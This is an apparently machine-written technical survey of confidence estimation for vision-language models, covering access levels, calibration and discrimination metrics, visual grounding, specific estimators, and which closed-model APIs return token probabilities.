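# Confidence estimation for vision-language models: black-box, white-box and training-free methods

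## What a confidence score is and where a vision-language model can supply one

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and, in its generative form, writes a text answer. People ask these models about photographs, medical scans, charts and scanned documents. The models write fluently whether or not they are correct, so the wording of an answer is a poor guide to its reliability. A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that indicates how likely a particular answer is to be correct. Producing this score is called confidence estimation.

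A confidence estimator can use a model's output text and, if the user has access, the computation that produces it. Black-box access provides only the text, grey-box access adds token probabilities, and white-box access also includes the model's internals.

### From image to answer

A user might show a vision-language model a photograph of a banana on a kitchen counter and ask, "What colour is the banana?" A typical model processes the photograph and question with three components, which *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists as a vision encoder, a projector and a language model.

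The vision encoder cuts the image into small squares called patches and turns each one into a vector, or list of numbers. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the encoder splits an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring vectors until 256 remain, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). These vectors are the visual tokens. The projector converts each one to the vector length the language model uses. The visual tokens and the question's text tokens, which are words or pieces of words, then form a single sequence.

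Vision-language models differ in how they pass images to the language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes encoders with an adjustable limit of 70 to 1,120 visual tokens per image. It also describes a 12-billion-parameter version with no separate encoder, in which one matrix multiplication feeds raw patches to the language model. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama 3.2 Vision brings images in through cross-attention instead of placing them in the token sequence. An estimator that relies on visual tokens in the sequence would have none to use in that model.

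The language model passes the sequence through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one vector, called the hidden state, for each position, and the attention mechanism lets each position draw on others. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) lists 62 layers and hidden states of 5,376 numbers for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The hidden state at the last position of the prompt can draw on the whole image and question. The model uses the final-layer hidden state at that position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.90 for "yellow", 0.06 for "green" and 0.04 for all other tokens combined. The software picks the most probable token, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds that token to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating the process until the chosen token is an end marker.

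An estimator can take a signal at five points along this route.

| Point | Signal | In the banana example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whether the answer changes when someone alters the image or rewords the question | The model still answers "yellow" after someone blacks out the photograph |
| Attention | How much weight falls on the visual tokens and how much on the text | Little weight on the patches that show the banana |
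| Hidden states | Patterns that a small classifier can link to correct answers | The 5,376 numbers at the last position of the prompt |
| Token probabilities | The probability of the answer, or the spread over alternatives | 0.90 for "yellow" |
| Text | A confidence that the model writes out, or agreement among repeated answers | "Yellow, 95% sure"; nine of ten repeats match |

The points differ in when they can supply a score as well as in the access they require. The hidden state at the end of the prompt exists before the model writes a word, so a system that reads it can flag a doubtful question in advance, as Khanmohammadi and colleagues observe. Agreement among repeated answers can be measured only after the model has answered several times.

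### Confidence in one answer, uncertainty about an input

Uncertainty and confidence describe different things, although researchers often treat them as opposites. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, write uncertainty as U(x), which depends only on the input x, and confidence as C(x, y), which also depends on a particular answer y. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the capital of France. Measuring uncertainty requires the whole distribution over Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and other candidates, whereas measuring confidence in "Paris" requires only the probability of that answer.

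Suppose the banana is half ripe and the model gives 0.6 to "yellow", 0.3 to "green" and 0.1 to "brown". The entropy of this distribution, a standard measure of spread, is −Σ p ln p, or about 0.90. It stays at 0.90 whichever answer the software happens to draw. Confidence is 0.6 if the answer is "yellow" and 0.1 if it is "brown", and someone with "brown" on the screen wants the 0.1. Lin, Trivedi and Sun found that confidence was the more reliable indicator of whether a given response was correct. The basic confidence score for a written answer **s** is the joint probability of its tokens,

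$$C(x,\mathbf{s})=\prod_i \hat p(s_i \mid s_{<i},x),$$

where $s_i$ is the i-th token and $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. Because every factor is at most 1, the product tends to shrink as answers get longer, whether or not they are correct.

Many estimators nonetheless measure uncertainty and use its negative as the confidence score. This works acceptably when the answer is the model's most probable one, because a concentrated distribution then gives that answer a high probability. It works badly when the model samples an improbable answer, such as "brown".

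A system can use a confidence score to decide whether to return an answer or withhold it, with a cut-off that depends on how serious an error would be. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, add that a low score can also prompt the system to pass the question to a person, trigger a separate check, or send it to a stronger model. The right response also depends on the source of the uncertainty. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, use photographs and questions from blind people to distinguish uncertainty that comes from the image, from the question, or from a mismatch between them. If the kitchen was dark, the user should retake the picture. If the counter holds one green banana and one yellow one, a new picture will not help, so the user should say which banana they mean.

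A single confidence score does not distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues tested only whether scores separate each kind of problematic input from clean inputs. Mismatches between image and question were the hardest kind to detect on eight of nine models. So a system needs evidence about the image besides the score to ask for a better photograph rather than just decline to answer.

### Calibration and discrimination

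To judge an estimator, researchers collect its scores for many answers and mark each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Marking by hand is slow, so recent studies often use a language model instead. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, which agreed with human markers on 98.3% of 350 audited items. Seifi and colleagues point out that a single mark suits a one-word answer better than a paragraph, because one wrong claim can cause the whole paragraph to be marked wrong.

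A good confidence score has both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the scores match the fraction of answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the first. It sorts n answers into b bins by score and compares the average score in each bin, conf(B_j), with the share of correct answers there, acc(B_j):

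$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{j=1}^{b}\frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_j)-\text{acc}(B_j)\bigr|$$

Ten bins of equal width are a common choice, and lower is better. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each score p_k and the mark o_k:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(p_k-o_k)^2$$

Lower is again better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score (s⁺) than a randomly chosen incorrect one (s⁻), with ties counting one half:

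$$\text{AUROC}=P(s^+>s^-)+\tfrac12 P(s^+=s^-)$$

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.5. AUCPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, also measures ranking, but its chance level is the share of correct answers, so its values are hard to compare between models with different accuracy.

Suppose a model gives ten answers. Five have a confidence score of 0.9, and four of those are correct. The other five have a score of 0.6, and two of those are correct.

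- **ECE.** The first group is off by |0.9 − 0.8| = 0.1 and the second by |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.2. Each holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.
- **Brier score.** The first group contributes 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 and the second 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40. The total of 2.25 over ten answers gives 0.225.
- **AUROC.** Six correct and four incorrect answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 12 pairs and ties in 10, which gives (12 + 5)/24 = 17/24, or about 0.71.

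If all ten scores are changed to 0.6, ECE falls to 0, a perfect result, because six of the ten answers are correct. AUROC falls to 0.5, because every pair is a tie and the score no longer helps anyone choose which answers to trust. Conversely, if every correct answer scores 0.02 and every incorrect one scores 0.01, AUROC is 1 but ECE is about 0.58. An evaluation therefore has to report both properties.

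The Brier score combines calibration with how well the confidence scores separate better groups of answers from worse ones. In the ten-answer example, a constant score of 0.6 has a Brier score of 0.24. The example's scores add 0.025 for miscalibration and subtract 0.04 for separating a better group from a worse one, which gives 0.225. Lower is better, so the constant score does slightly worse overall even though it is perfectly calibrated.

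In practice, a constant score can match the ECE of training-free confidence estimators. Seifi and colleagues compared such estimators on twelve models, using labelled examples to convert each estimator's raw scores to probabilities. Every estimator then had an ECE of 0.11 to 0.13, the same as predicting one fixed error rate for every question. The estimators' average AUROCs still ranged from 0.59 to 0.74, and the Brier score put them in much the same order as AUROC did.

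ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. For the same estimator, Khanmohammadi and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.071 across five models and an ECE of 0.056 when the answers from all five are pooled. Pooling can lower ECE because overconfidence on one model can cancel underconfidence on another when both fall in the same bin.

### When the image contributes nothing

Confidence estimation is harder for vision-language models than for text-only models because a model can be confident in an answer without using the image. Bananas in text are mostly yellow, so a language model trained on that text can give "yellow" a high probability whatever the photograph shows. Visual grounding is the extent to which an answer depends on the image and not only on the wording of the question. One way to test it is to replace the photograph with a black rectangle. If the probability of "yellow"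 stays at 0.90, the photograph contributed nothing to the answer, even though the answer is fluent, confident and, for most bananas, correct.

Ahmed and colleagues define the grounding of a whole model as

$$G=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid Q,V)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid Q,V')\bigr)\bigr],$$

where Q is the question, V its image and V′ another image drawn independently for the same question. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. G is zero exactly when the distribution over answers does not change with the image.

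They also prove that ordinary training does little to prevent this. The best model with G = 0 has a training loss that exceeds the overall minimum only by the information the image adds once the question is known. When the answer can be guessed from the question alone, that gap is small. Across the ten domains they studied, 46% of the questions were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five models. That count is generous, since one lucky guess among the five is enough. The benefit of the image varied widely between domains, with accuracy rising by 1 percentage point in one and by 77 in another.

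Frontier models show the same behaviour. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images they had not supplied. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. On six standard benchmarks, four frontier models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy without the images. This ratio is not adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, so it overstates how much the questions reveal about the answers.

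For questions written directly from the image, however, *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) found that open models had negligible accuracy without it. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA's accuracy on 300 questions fell from 0.94 to 0.88 and then 0.78 as more of the image was blacked out, and to 0.50, no better than chance, with no image. Grounding therefore varies from question to question, and a model's average grounding reveals little about any particular answer.

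Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested whether individual answers depended on the image by replacing each image with a random photograph. The first token of the answer stayed the same for 30% of test items on Gemma 3 27B and for 63% on DeepSeek-VL2. Some of these unchanged answers may still have been grounded in the image, because nearly a third of the test items ask whether an object is present, and "no" is often right for both pictures. On some models, the unchanged answers were more accurate than the rest (71% against 59% for Gemma). Many of them answered questions with a standard answer, such as the colour of a banana. A confidence score should stay high on those questions, because it is meant to predict correctness, and an answer can be correct without being grounded in the image.

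The harm comes when the picture is unusual. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) show models a picture in which a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum and ask what he wrote. Most mainstream models reply 114, the correct total. Across 4,500 questions about rare but real scenes, they measured how often a model, once given the image, repeated the wrong answer it had given without it. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 72% for the weakest open model. In most model families, larger models had lower rates, although they had no consistent advantage in certain categories. The questions deliberately use images that contradict expectations, so rates in everyday use should be lower.

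*Mirage Probes* (2026) argues that an ungrounded answer cannot be identified from the output alone, and labels answers by comparing responses with and without the image. Token probabilities can also mislead. In the image-swap test, 4% to 14% of all items, depending on the model, had a wrong answer whose first token stayed the same and had a probability above 0.8.

A well-calibrated score can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 90 of 100 photographs show yellow bananas and 10 show green ones. A model that answered "yellow" every time, with a score of 0.9, would have an ECE of 0. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because the ten wrong answers would have the same score as the 90 right ones.

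## Sorting methods by access, input signal and training

Any confidence estimator can be classified by the access it requires to the model, the signal it uses as input, and whether it was fitted to labelled answers.

Access levels are nested. Someone who hosts an open model can run every kind of estimator on it, including those that use only its text, while users of a closed model can run only those the provider's interface allows. It is therefore useful to label each estimator by the lowest level of access it requires.

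The signal is whichever of the five points between image and answer the estimator reads. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts 35 estimators for text-only models into four groups by signal: token probabilities, consistency among several outputs, internal states, and self-checking, in which the model judges its own answer. The signal depends partly on access, since a text-only interface doesn't expose hidden states. But the same signal can be available at more than one level of access. An estimator that measures agreement among repeated answers needs only their text if it counts them, but needs token probabilities if it weights them.

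An estimator is trained if it has parameters fitted to answers marked correct or incorrect, and training-free otherwise. Both terms describe the estimator, not the vision-language model, whose own weights usually stay fixed.

### The grid

Access and training are separate choices, and every combination of the two is possible.

| Access | Training-free | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The confidence a model states, or the share of repeated answers that match | A classifier that combines stated confidence, agreement and answer length |
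| Grey-box | The average token probability of the answer | LARS, a small network that reads the question, the answer and its token probabilities |
| White-box | Token probabilities reweighted by attention | A probe on hidden states |

LARS converts each token probability to one of a set of discrete levels so that the network can process it alongside the words. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a grey-box, trained method for vision-language models. The method fits a logistic regression to five features of a multiple-choice answer, including the probability of the chosen option, the model's stated confidence in it, and how closely the two agree. The weights cannot be negative, so a stronger signal never lowers the score.

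None of the 35 estimators that Kang and colleagues list is both black-box and trained, but one would be easy to build. A developer could put 1,000 questions to a model, grade the answers, and fit a logistic regression to three numbers taken from the text: the stated confidence, the share of repeated answers that match, and the length of the answer. On Gemma 4 12B, Wang and colleagues found that answer length alone separated poor images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy, a measure of disagreement among sampled answers. The model refused to answer 71% of the questions about poor images, so length may mostly be a sign of refusal, and a trained classifier could pick up the same shortcut.

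In practice, most trained estimators are white-box. By Kang and colleagues' labels, six of the 13 white-box estimators are trained, compared with one of the 11 grey-box estimators and none of the 11 black-box ones. A likely reason is that a stated "95%" and a token probability of 0.90 are already numbers between 0 and 1, while a hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers with no obvious interpretation. A trained classifier is a natural way to turn that list into a score.

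### When the score arrives and how many calls it takes

Two practical questions remain. Does the score come before or after the answer, and how many times must the model run?

A score computed before the answer can save the computation needed to generate it, but it rates the question rather than a particular answer, so "yellow" and "brown" get the same score for the half-ripe banana. This limitation disappears when the model always picks the most probable token, because each question then has only one answer. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used that setting throughout.

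The number of model calls a method needs is harder to determine from published classifications. Kang and colleagues divide estimators into those that need a single output and those that need several, counting answers rather than calls. They put P(True) in the single-output group, although it needs one call to generate an answer and a second for the model to judge whether that answer is correct.

### Seven baselines

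Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared BICR, their own trained probe, with seven existing confidence estimators. The table below follows their overview of those seven and adds the access each formula requires, when the score becomes available, and any extra calls it needs.

| Method | What it reads | Their access label | Access required | Trained | Score arrives | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
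| P(True) | The probability of "yes" when the model judges its own answer | Token-logit access | Grey-box | No | After | 1 |
| Self-Probing | A confidence the model states in a follow-up reply | Black-box | Black-box | No | After | 1 |
| Prompt Ensembles | Token probabilities of the answers to eleven wordings of the question | Black-box | Grey-box | No | After | 10, plus one to write the new wordings |
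| P(I Know) | The final-layer hidden state at the end of the prompt | White-box (hidden states) | White-box | Yes | Before | None |
| SAPLMA | The final-layer hidden state at the end of the answer | White-box (hidden states) | White-box | Yes | After | None |
| InternalInspector | Attention, feed-forward and output states at every layer | White-box (all-layer hidden states) | White-box | Yes | After | None |
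| CCPS | How the model's predictions shift when its hidden states are nudged | White-box (hidden states and gradients) | White-box | Yes | After | None, but extra computation for every answer token |

"None" applies only if the software keeps the hidden states while the model generates the answer. Otherwise, the model has to process the prompt and answer again to recover them.

The white-box methods differ greatly in what they need from the model. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, P(I Know) uses one vector of 5,376 numbers, while InternalInspector uses three such vectors at each of 62 layers, or almost a million numbers. CCPS also needs gradients, which show how a small change to a hidden state would change the output. Software that returns only the final hidden state is enough for P(I Know) and SAPLMA, but not for InternalInspector or CCPS.

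Methods with more access to a model do not always estimate confidence better. Averaged over five models, CCPS had an AUROC of 0.63, while Self-Probing, which needs only text, had 0.66. P(I Know) reached 0.77 using a single vector, but its settings were tuned for each model, while CCPS ran with its published settings, so part of the gap between them reflects tuning.

### Where the labels mislead

A method's published label can misstate the access it needs, so a method chosen by label may not run on a given model. Khanmohammadi and colleagues label Prompt Ensembles black-box, but their version averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer, which a text-only interface does not provide. Their main text also describes P(True) as treating the model as a black box, while their overview lists it under token-logit access.

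Part of the confusion comes from papers using different numbers of access levels. Kang and colleagues use three. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses two and counts everything beyond the output text as white-box. Its white-box group therefore includes the average token probability, which some paid interfaces return, alongside methods that need the model's weights. Dang and colleagues, by contrast, call their protocol black-box because it uses no weights or gradients, although it reads the probability of the token that names the chosen option.

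| Method | Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Ou and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | – | Grey-box | White-box | White-box | Grey-box |
| P(True) | Black-box in the text, token-logit access in the overview | Black-box | White-box | White-box | Grey-box |
| Prompt Ensembles | Black-box | – | – | – | Grey-box |
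| Semantic entropy | – | Grey-box | White-box | White-box in the literature review, black-box in the experiments | Black-box or grey-box, depending on the version |
| Semantic density | – | Black-box | White-box | – | Grey-box |

Semantic entropy has two labels in one paper because two formulas share the name. Both sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how spread out the groups are, but they weight the groups differently. Suppose a model answers the banana question ten times, and seven answers mean yellow and three mean green. One formula counts the answers in each group, which requires only text and gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and an entropy of 0.61. The other uses token probabilities. If the ten answers consist of three distinct strings, "Yellow", "It is yellow" and "Green", with probabilities of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.20, adding these up within each group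 and rescaling the totals to sum to 1 gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and an entropy of 0.56. Wang and colleagues used counts for the Gemini models, whose token probabilities are not available, but their literature review follows the usual description of the method, which uses token probabilities.

A user can also approximate P(True) from the model's text output alone by asking it several times whether its answer is correct and taking the share of "yes" replies. This takes more calls and gives a coarser score, since ten replies allow only eleven possible values. This version is black-box, unlike the one in the overview, which reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from a single reply.

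Semantic density scores an answer by how close it is in meaning to other sampled answers. Kang and colleagues label it black-box, but the formula they give weights each sampled answer by its probability under the model. Without the weights, the method could run on text alone, but published results for the weighted formula might not carry over.

Papers also use different terms for training. Ou and colleagues put P(I Know) under fine-tuning, which also covers methods that update the language model itself. Khanmohammadi and colleagues leave the model frozen and train only a small separate network. A reader who takes "fine-tuning" literally might rule the method out as needing too much compute.

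In most of these cases, the access a method needs is clear from its formula. If the formula contains the probability of a token or of a whole answer, the method needs at least grey-box access, whatever its label. If the formula contains a hidden state, an attention weight or a gradient, the method needs white-box access.

### Training-free methods can still need labels

A training-free method computes its raw score without training, but using that score usually still takes some labelled answers. For example, a company that wants 95% of the answers it shows to be correct has to label a few hundred answers as right or wrong, then find the score above which 95% are right. Without those labels, it can't tell whether the cut-off should be 0.7 or 0.99.

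Turning a raw score into a probability also requires labels, as it did in the comparison by Seifi and colleagues. The simplest correction needs only the model's accuracy. Dang and colleagues shift every score by the same amount on the log-odds scale until the average score equals the accuracy. If a model gives every answer 0.9 but is right 70% of the time, the shift lowers every score to 0.7. The shift keeps the scores in the same order, so it improves calibration without changing discrimination.

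Some training-free estimators need a set of reference questions, though not marked answers. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the hidden state for a new question lies from those for the reference questions, taking into account how the reference set is spread out. Kang and colleagues list it as needing no training, but it requires estimating an average and a covariance matrix from the reference hidden states. For hidden states of 5,376 numbers, the matrix has about 14 million distinct entries, whereas the BICR probe, which counts as trained, has 1.6 million parameters on average.

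Trained methods do not always require users to label their own data by hand. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained every probe on 20,000 questions from GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, and used another 5,000 to choose settings. They tested the probes on GQA, medical images and financial charts. A language model marked all the answers. The marks do not transfer between models, because each model gets different questions right. The probes may not transfer either, since one trained on Gemma 3's 5,376 numbers cannot accept the 2,560 that DeepSeek-VL2 produces.

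### What closed models return

Which methods can be used on a closed model depends mainly on whether the provider returns token probabilities. Providers express these as log-probabilities, or logprobs. For example, a logprob of −0.105 corresponds to a probability of 0.90.

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for its programming interface, lists images as a possible input and logprobs as an optional output in the version of 10 September 2026. Support depends on the model and its settings. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error that the GPT-5 series can return: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Another developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that GPT-5.1 returned logprobs when its reasoning effort was set to "none", but returned an empty list when the request also asked for structured output, which forces the answer into a fixed format.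 GPT-4.1 returned logprobs even with structured output. These reports cover text prompts and older models, so requests with images to newer models need separate testing.

Google introduced logprobs for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but newer models no longer return them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day and then failed with an error. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*) and was told that the change was intentional and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs. A forum reply is weaker evidence than formal documentation, but Wang and colleagues, who consulted Google's model cards on 2 October 2026, also report that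 the Gemini models they tested (3.8 Flash, 3.1 Pro and 3.1 Flash-Lite) do not expose token probabilities.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documents a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models. In the version of 23 October 2026, the layer accepts images but ignores requests for logprobs. It ignores most unsupported fields without an error message, so a program can request logprobs and get neither the values nor an error. Anthropic intends the layer mainly for testing, and the page does not cover the company's native interface.

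On this evidence, users of Gemini 3.X models, and of Claude through the compatibility layer, have black-box access. Users of GPT-5.1 can get grey-box access by turning off reasoning, but this may reduce accuracy on hard questions. Dang and colleagues describe token probabilities as readily available through standard interfaces. That was true of GPT-4o, one of the closed models they tested, but it is not reliably true of newer ones.

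### How to audit access

The failures above suggest a procedure for finding out what access a deployment really has.

1. **Write the exact request.** Include a real image, the model version, the output format and the reasoning setting that the finished system will use. The GPT-5.1 case shows that changing the output format alone can remove the logprobs.
2. **Ask for logprobs and inspect the reply.** The absence of an error proves nothing, because the interface may ignore the field or return an empty list. Check that there is a number for every token of the answer.
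3. **Count the alternatives.** Some methods need the probabilities of tokens the model did not choose. P(True) compares two options, "A" for no and "B" for yes. If the interface returns only the most probable token, the comparison is incomplete. The same option can also appear as several tokens, such as "A", "a" and "(A)", so ask for as many alternatives as the interface allows.
4. **Test repeated sampling.** Send the same question ten times at a temperature above zero, where temperature is the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. Check that the answers to a hard question vary. Anthropic's compatibility layer returns one answer per request and caps the temperature at 1, so ten samples take ten requests.
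5. **Test altered inputs.** Send the question with a black image and with a different wording. Both are possible with black-box access, but a model may refuse to answer about a black image, and an estimator that compares the two answers has to handle refusals.
6. **For an open model, list what the serving software keeps.** Having the weights makes white-box methods possible in principle. Check separately for the final hidden state, the hidden states at every layer, the attention weights and the gradients.
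7. **Record the date and repeat the test.** Run it on a schedule and whenever the model version changes. A system that depends on logprobs also needs a fallback that uses only text, since the provider can withdraw them overnight.

The result is a list of signals, which is more useful than a single label. For example, a team with logprobs for the chosen token but not for alternative tokens could compute the average token probability but could not run P(True) as published.

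### Models that match images to labels

The scheme so far applies to models that write text. Other vision-language models choose from a list of labels. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a single vector called an embedding. To classify a photograph, the user supplies labels such as "a photo of a banana", and the model picks the label whose embedding is most similar to the image's.

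The standard confidence score converts the similarities $s_k$ to probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)},$$

and takes the largest. The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences count. It is about 0.01 in CLIP. Suppose a photograph has similarities of 0.30 to "banana", 0.28 to "lemon" and 0.25 to "plantain". The probabilities are then 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01, so the confidence in "banana" is 0.88. If the user deletes "lemon" from the list, the confidence rises to 0.99, although neither the photograph nor its similarity to "banana" has changed. The score measures how far the best label beats the others on the list. It can be high even if none of them is right.

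CLIP's softmax score uses similarities as its input signal and needs no training. Access has to be defined differently for CLIP, because it has no text answer or token probabilities. An interface might return only the chosen label, or the similarities as well, or the embeddings too. The softmax score needs the similarities, so it is the counterpart of a grey-box method. Embeddings are long lists of numbers, like hidden states, but they are CLIP's normal output, so an interface can provide them without exposing the model's weights or inner layers. The question of timing mostly does not apply, because the model produces its label in one step.

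*To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) introduces TrustVLM, a training-free estimator for such models. It uses the fact that some classes are easier to tell apart by comparing images with other images than with text. TrustVLM stores an average embedding of example images for each class. When the model predicts "banana", TrustVLM measures how similar the new photograph is to the stored banana average and combines this with the softmax score. If the photograph matches the word "banana" but does not look like the example bananas, the confidence falls. Across 17 datasets, its largest improvement in AUROC over earlier methods was 9.14%. TrustVLM fits no parameters to correct and incorrect predictions, but it is another training-free method that needs labels, because someone has to supply example images for each class.

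ViLU, which Lafon, Karmim and colleagues introduced in *ViLU: Learning Vision-Language Uncertainties for Failure Prediction* (2025), trains a small network on predictions marked right or wrong to output the probability that a new prediction is wrong. The network takes the embedding of the image, the embedding of the predicted label, and a mixture of all the candidate labels' embeddings, weighted by their relevance to the image. The mixture is included because the reliability of a prediction depends on the alternatives. "Banana" is a safer prediction when the other labels are "car" and "dog" than when they are "lemon" and "plantain". ViLU needs only the embeddings, not access to the model that produced them. It predicted errors better than earlier methods on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and on two large collections of captioned web images, CC12M and LAION-400M.

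## Confidence the model states in words

With black-box access, the simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to state one, as in "Yellow, 95% sure". Researchers call this verbalized confidence. The model generates the number like any other text, so answers it marks as 95% sure are not necessarily right 95% of the time.

### Self-Probing

The standard procedure is Self-Probing, one of the seven baselines that Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested. It has three steps.

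1. **Get an answer.** Send the image and question, and save the reply, here "Yellow".
2. **Ask for a percentage.** Send a second prompt that repeats the question, gives "Yellow" as a possible answer, and asks, "How likely is the above answer to be correct?" The prompt specifies the format of the reply: the word "Confidence", then a number from 0 to 100 and a percent sign.
3. **Parse the number.** Find it with a regular expression, which is a search pattern for text in a fixed form, and divide by 100. "Confidence: 95%" becomes 0.95.

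The procedure needs only the model's text output and one extra call. The second request should include the image again, because if the interface keeps no record of the first request, the model would otherwise have to judge "Yellow" from the wording alone. The prompt does not identify who wrote the possible answer, so the procedure can also rate answers from another model or a person.

A variant that uses less compute asks for the answer and the confidence in one reply. Dang and colleagues extend this to multiple-choice questions by asking for a probability for every option. The probabilities do not have to sum to 1, so the model can rate two options as plausible, or none.

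Some replies contain no confidence number, and the developer has to decide how to handle them. Dang and colleagues fill in 50 out of 100. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOR*, fill in full confidence, so that a model cannot look better calibrated by leaving the number out. A deployed system can instead ask the model again.

The more serious problem is that the scores bunch near the top. In the tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, Self-Probing gave nearly all answers, right or wrong, a score above 0.8, although the five models answered only 55% to 69% of the questions correctly. Recalibrating with labelled answers can correct the overconfidence but cannot separate answers that share the same score. When most scores fall in a narrow range, raising the cut-off slightly can also withhold a large share of the answers. The order of scores within that range still helps somewhat to distinguish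 correct answers from wrong ones, as the average AUROC of 0.66 shows.

### Which models state better numbers

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, tested whether this overconfidence depends on the kind of model by comparing three categories. Instruction-tuned models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL, learn mainly to follow requests. Text-reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, write out intermediate steps before answering. Visual-reasoning models, of which the study included only OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, also use the image within those steps.

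The models answered questions on image understanding, video understanding, factual knowledge and visual mathematics. Each reply contained reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The table shows accuracy and ECE on two of the benchmarks, MMMU-Pro (university-level questions about images) and MathVision (competition mathematics with diagrams).

| Model | Category | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVision accuracy | MathVision ECE |
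|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Visual reasoning | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | Visual reasoning | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | Text reasoning | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| Kimi-VL Thinking | Text reasoning | 45.2% | 0.433 | 30.5% | 0.598 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction-tuned | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Instruction-tuned | 53.8% | 0.392 | 40.8% | 0.580 |
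| Kimi-VL Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 38.7% | 0.492 | 28.3% | 0.612 |

When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average stated confidence minus its accuracy. If this holds for GPT-4.1 on MathVision, its stated confidence averaged about 97%, while its accuracy was 43%. The stated confidence of o3 averaged at most 67%, and its accuracy was 56%.

Xuan and colleagues found slightly better calibration in text-reasoning models than in comparable instruction-tuned ones. On MMMU-Pro, the Thinking version of Kimi-VL had an ECE 0.059 lower than the Instruct version and accuracy 6.5 percentage points higher. Average stated confidence was about 88% in both versions, so the lower ECE came from more correct answers rather than more cautious self-assessment.

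The visual-reasoning models stated lower confidence. On MMMU-Pro, o1 and o3 had similar accuracy, but average stated confidence was about 95% for o1 and at most 78% for o3. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning with images. That is plausible, but two closed models from one company are weak evidence for it. On both benchmarks in the table, ECE differed more between o3 and o4-mini, which both reason with images, than between o4-mini and o1, so something else in how OpenAI trained o3 must matter too.

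Xuan and colleagues also compared the usual setting, an image with a typed question, with one that put the whole question inside the image. Accuracy and calibration were both worse in the second setting, even for o3 and o4-mini, and the instruction-tuned models had ECEs above 0.4.

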